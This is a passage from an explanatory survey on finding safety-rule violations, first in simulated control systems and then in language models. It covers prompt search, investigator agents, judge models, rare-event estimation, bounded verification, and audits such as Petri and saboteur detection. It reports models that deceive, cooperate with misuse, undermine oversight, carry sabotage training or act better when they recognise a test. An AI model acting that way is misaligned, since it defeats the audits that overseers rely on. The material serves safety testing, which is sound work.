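| AT54: the same for fourth gear | 47.9 | 102.5 | 23.3 | 161 |
| CC1: the gap between the last two of five cars never exceeds 40 | 16.4 | 192 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| CC4: within any 30 seconds, that gap starts a 5-second stretch at 8 or more | 0 of 10 runs | no result | 43.6 (8 of 10 runs) | no result |

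CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent as an adversary that chooses inputs while the simulation runs and is rewarded for moves that contribute to a violation. GLLMPro gives a language model, GPT-5, the rule, the signal names and the scores so far, then prompts it to propose inputs. The simulator determines whether the rule is broken, so a bad proposal wastes at most one simulation.

Random testing nearly matched the best tools on AT53 and beat GLLMPro on AT54, so a tool's success on a rule means little without comparing it with random testing. AT1 is hard for random testing, probably because several throttle values must be near their maximum while the brake stays near zero, though anyone who knows what a throttle does can guess such an input.

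Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps. A small language model given only numbered inputs and scores needed 25.2 simulations on average to break AT1 and failed in one run of ten. When they added the rule and the signal names, it needed 1.4 and never failed. With a stronger model, their tool ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 rules in their comparison with the 2025 competition's results. The benchmarks have been public for years, so they may also have been in the models' training data.

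The language model did badly where the names gave little help. On a rule about a neural network that positions a magnet, it found a counterexample in one of ten runs, with a limit of 100 simulations per run, while random testing found one in every run, after 38.6 simulations on average. The language model also took about 82 seconds per proposal and simulation on the gearbox model, so it saves time only when simulations are slow.

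One benchmark has a recurrent neural network controlling a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a simulation. No entrant found a violation. Part-X, one of the search methods, also estimates how much of the input space violates a rule, and its upper limit for the condenser was 0.0027 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. This is weak evidence that violations are rare, because Part-X also gave an upper limit of zero for the second-gear version of the gearbox rule, even though it had found violations in all ten runs and random testing needed only about 74 simulations to find one.

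## Language models, where unsafe output is hard to define formally

A language model takes a written prompt and returns a written response. An unsafe response can, for example, make a false medical claim or reveal a stranger's private address. The task is still to find an input whose output breaks a rule, but with text, both defining the rule and searching for the input are harder.

### What changes when the input is text

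A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the response ends.

Tokens are discrete, so a search can't change a prompt in small steps along a gradient. The search can use the gradient to estimate which token replacement might help, but only by extending a linear approximation over a large jump. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also allows more than 10^140 possible prompts of 30 tokens.

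Prompts also have no equivalent of the small box of perturbed inputs around an image. Two images that differ only by slight noise should get the same label, but adding "not" to a question can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewriting a request without adversarial intent can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

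The same prompt can also produce different responses. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 requests they should refuse. For each request, they compared the response built by always taking the most probable token with 10,000 randomly sampled responses. A judging model classified each response as harmful or not.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
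|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Unless unlikely tokens are excluded during sampling, a language model assigns every text some probability after every prompt. Every prompt then violates a rule that forbids a text outright, so a useful rule instead requires the chance of a bad response to be at most τ for every prompt in some region. A counterexample is a prompt for which the chance exceeds τ, and one bad response may not establish that. If τ is 1 in 1,000, one bad response in ten samples is strong evidence of a violation, but one in 10,000 samples is not.

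A bad response is also hard to define. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide in general whether a piece of code is secure. Testers therefore use substitutes for a formal definition.

### Three substitutes for a formal property

The strictest substitute is an exact test on the output string. In one of Wadhwa and colleagues' tests, a response breaks the rule if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked archive. A counterexample is a prompt with a recorded response that contains one of these addresses, which anyone can confirm with a text search. The test misses an address that the model spells out in words. Exact tests can also flag harmless text. For example, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses short lists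 of banned terms, and one list includes acetic acid, the acid in vinegar.

A second option is *the probability of a specified output*. The tester chooses a response y and computes p(y | x), the probability that the model gives exactly that response to prompt x. This takes one pass through the model, and the probability rises gradually as the prompt gets closer to producing y, whereas a string test only passes or fails. A prompt is a counterexample if the probability exceeds a chosen limit.

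This measure can be far too low because it ignores other wordings. If a model gives each of a sentence's ten tokens a probability of one half, the sentence has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, even if the model nearly always expresses the same idea in other words. The measure can also be high for an uninteresting reason, such as a prompt that asks the model to repeat the sentence.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three measures of the same behaviour: the probability of one specific sentence, the probability of a key word given the part of the sentence before it, and the share of sampled responses that contain the key word. The first two are quick to compute. The third is closest to what the tester wants to know, but it needs many samples.

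The most flexible substitute for a formal definition is *a score from a judging model* for whether the response meets a written description. A counterexample is a prompt whose responses the judge too often marks as violations. Angell and colleagues use a judge that gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful.

Even a small error rate matters when a judge reads thousands of responses to each request. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to about 63 per cent of the requests in the test, even if the model never did anything harmful. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate, because the judge flagged at least one response to only 17.9 per cent of requests. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the responses, a rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced a higher percentage. But the judge may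 make more mistakes when another model refuses in a different style.

### Whether these are still counterexamples

Searching for unsafe language model output can be seen as the same search with a weaker specification. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define their problem with a formal yes-or-no property of the output, and note that a judge's answer can supply one. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, given the code and a fixed question about bugs, ends its reply with "YES". If the judge's settings are also fixed, this rule is as definite as a limit on an aircraft network's score. Wadhwa and colleagues note that every verifier's guarantee is relative to the specification it is given. Formal rules can also be wrong. Property 2 of ACAS Xu, for example, forbade acceptable behaviour.

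The opposing view is that a counterexample is less convincing when nobody can state the safety rule without relying on a judging model. An engineer can read "y1 ≤ 1500" once and decide whether it is the right rule for every input, but nobody can read a judging model that way. The judge may be reliable on ordinary responses but wrong on strange ones, and an optimiser that maximises the judge's score will favour responses that it wrongly flags as unsafe. The same problem arises when a search targets an inaccurate model of a physical system.

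This objection is strong against findings that rest only on a judge's score, but weak against string tests, such as a search for a leaked address, because the result doesn't depend on who checks. For judge-scored findings, the remedy is to use the judge to search, then sample the prompt again and have a person read the responses. Findings that pass this check are good evidence of a fault, but they depend on that person's judgement, and two careful readers may disagree about sycophancy, though not about a number.

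### Searching for a prompt

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early approach that treats the search as discrete optimisation. Its algorithm, ARCA, searches for a prompt and a response together, so that the pair fits a description and the model produces the response from the prompt. For example, ARCA found French prompts that the model continued in English, and prompts that led to a particular name.

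Searches of this kind often end in strings of gibberish that no user would type. Such a string is a genuine counterexample to a rule about all prompts, but it says little about ordinary use. Newer methods train a language model to write the prompts. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train an *investigator* in four steps:

1. Run the target model on ordinary prompts and record its responses.
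2. Train the investigator to do the reverse, predicting the prompt from the response.
3. Give it new target responses, let it propose several prompts for each, and train it to prefer those that make the response more probable.
4. Repeat the training with a penalty for strategies it has already found.

Without the last step, the investigator often learned only to ask the target to repeat the text. The full objective is

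average of log p(y | x) + β1 · (variety of the prompts) − β2 · (unnaturalness of the prompts),

where the constants β1 and β2 set the balance. Unnaturalness is high when the target model itself considers the prompt improbable as text.

The search starts from a question and an answer to elicit, which together describe the kind of output sought. For a hallucination, these could be "Why do veins appear blue?" and the false explanation that the blood lacks oxygen. The investigator first works out a response that would express this answer, then a prompt that would produce that response. A judging model decides whether the target model's actual response fits the description.

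Most of the experiments targeted Llama 3.1 8B, and the trained investigator models reached a hallucination rate of 85 per cent. That rate measures how well they can elicit false answers, not how often users encounter them.

If a behaviour appears in one response in 10,000, almost every prompt scores zero and the search has nothing to guide it, as on the flat parts of the toy drone network. Transluce, a nonprofit lab whose researchers worked on the investigators, addresses this by sampling from a second model to obtain a smoother reward, as described in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the reward is a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, the responses meet a criterion written in plain language.

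Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming method searches for categories of prompt that often lead a model to break a stated principle. Each category is a description in ordinary language that covers many possible user queries. A category serves as a kind of input region, and a fault that recurs throughout it is more likely to affect users than one that only an exact string triggers.

### Models that audit other models

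A single prompt can't reveal a fault that develops over a long conversation. In Anthropic's *Petri*, an auditor model converses with the target model over many turns and simulates the target's users and tools. Petri then scores the target's behaviour. Anthropic ran it on 14 frontier models with 111 starting instructions, and elicited deception, cooperation with misuse, and attempts to undermine oversight.

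Petri's findings depend on its judge, and its scenarios are invented. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* notes that judges may inherit biases and that an auditor may alert the target to the test. A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so the search would miss faults. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios, along with measures to make the scenarios more realistic. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has now handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

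An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, so researchers test auditors on models with deliberately planted faults. Benchmarks with planted counterexamples test verifiers in the same way. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator agent examined a model's internal values, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by testing. *AuditBench* (2026) compares tools for such agents on models with hidden behaviours. It runs the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, because a single run can succeed or fail by luck.

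Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit on five models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three that had been trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. With only three saboteurs, though, an audit that misses a third of such models on average would still catch all three about 30 per cent of the time. The saboteurs had also not been trained to conceal what they were doing, so the test doesn't show whether the audit would catch a model that hides its aims.

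### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

A developer who has found one bad prompt, or none, may still want to know how often failures will occur. If a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, the model will produce one harmful response a day on average. Measuring such a small probability by ordinary sampling would take millions of responses.

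*Importance sampling*, the reweighting that Uesato and colleagues used to estimate how often trained agents fail, also works for text. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.0001 in the target model and 0.1 in an altered version. About 100 of 1,000 samples from the altered version will be that response. Each counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of an occurrence, so the estimate is 100 · 0.001/1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the probability in the target model.

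Angell and colleagues apply this to the responses to a fixed prompt, using a version of the target model altered to misbehave more often. They matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and periodically shift effort towards the unfinished responses that look most likely to turn bad.

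Wu and Hilton study a different source of chance. Their prompts are random, while their models, which are tiny (one, two or four layers), always choose the most probable token. They estimate how often a random prompt makes a model output one particular token. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts for each of eight kinds of random text. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

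One approach is importance sampling, which uses gradients to guide the search towards prompts that produce the target token. The other, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find such a prompt. Its main version records the values in the model's last layer for random prompts and splits each record into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then pairs each part with every remainder, as if the two were independent, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

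Importance sampling gave better estimates, but it can fail wherever a counterexample search fails, because it needs at least one prompt that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton use a cryptographic hash function to show that estimating a probability can be easier than finding an example. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate the probability that a random input has that hash, since the function's outputs behave like random numbers.

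*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reran the comparison on the same small models. For the rarest tokens, the searches over prompts often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's results had no such zeros because they had adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know in practice.

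Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event, for example, could be split into six steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance. The method works on the model's internal values, so it estimates the event's probability without producing a prompt that triggers it. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it had the lowest error on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, as they may in an audit of catastrophic failures, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation beat it because extrapolation tends to overestimate.

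Jones, Tong and colleagues work with larger models and use a small test to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to elicit a given behaviour. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that it elicits the behaviour and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls roughly linearly as ψ increases. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to make the forecast.

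Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth for 86 per cent of the misuse cases. For the worst prompt, the average error across all the sizes tested was larger, a factor of about 50. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* explains that such forecasts are usually too high, but are too low if the test set contains no example of a rare type of failure that appears in deployment. A search for counterexamples can help by finding the type of failure that random test prompts missed.

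### Guarantees on what a model will write

An estimate can be too high or too low, but some methods produce guaranteed bounds. They treat the possible responses to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Multiplying the token probabilities along a branch gives the exact probability of that branch's text.

Nazeri and colleagues explore the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and add up the probabilities of those that do. The sum can't exceed the true probability of a harmful response, so it is a sound lower bound. They tested models such as Phi-4 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on individual prompts, with responses of up to 128 tokens. In one test, the bound was about 4 in 10 million, while ordinary sampling with the same effort could show only that the probability was below about 5 per cent. The true value could lie anywhere between the two, a range spanning a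 factor of more than 100,000. Because the method gives only a lower bound, it can prove that a model is able to produce harmful responses but can't prove that a model is safe.

BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, applies branch and bound to responses instead of input regions. It bounds the probability of an acceptable response from above and below, always extending the most probable unfinished response. Suppose complete responses with a total probability of 0.5 have passed the test, others with 0.2 have failed, and the remaining 0.3 is unfinished. The probability of an acceptable response then lies between 0.5 and 0.8. If the required probability is at least 0.9, BEAVER has proved a violation without finishing the remaining responses.

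They ran it on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and 300 prompts per task, most of the time for about two minutes per prompt. The responses were at most 16 tokens long for email addresses and 32 for the other two tasks. These counts add up the results for all five models:

| Task | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, by pattern matching | 592 | 214 | 694 |
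| Toxic text, by a classifier's score | 969 | 218 | 313 |

A "safe" prompt here may produce a violation up to 10 per cent of the time. The prompts included adversarial instructions, so the shares don't describe ordinary use. For toxic text, the proof applies to the classifier's verdict, which can be wrong about whether the text is toxic.

Each proof covers one prompt, whereas the verifiers for aircraft networks cover every input in a region. To cover more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw them at random from a stated collection and add a statistical guarantee. For each of the five models, they find with 95 per cent confidence that at least 42 per cent of the prompts in their email collection have more than a 10 per cent chance of producing a listed address.

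BEAVER was also used to check models that write out their reasoning before answering. When code drafted in the reasoning passed the security test, BEAVER still proved the final answer risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for another. Checking only the reasoning would have missed these violations.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) likewise explores the most probable continuations first and verifies only part of what the model could write. It checks these continuations against rules written in a logic for describing probabilities over time. Longer responses are the main obstacle for all these methods, because the number of branches grows exponentially with length. The methods also need the model's token probabilities, so developers can apply them to their own models, but outsiders who see only the finished text cannot.
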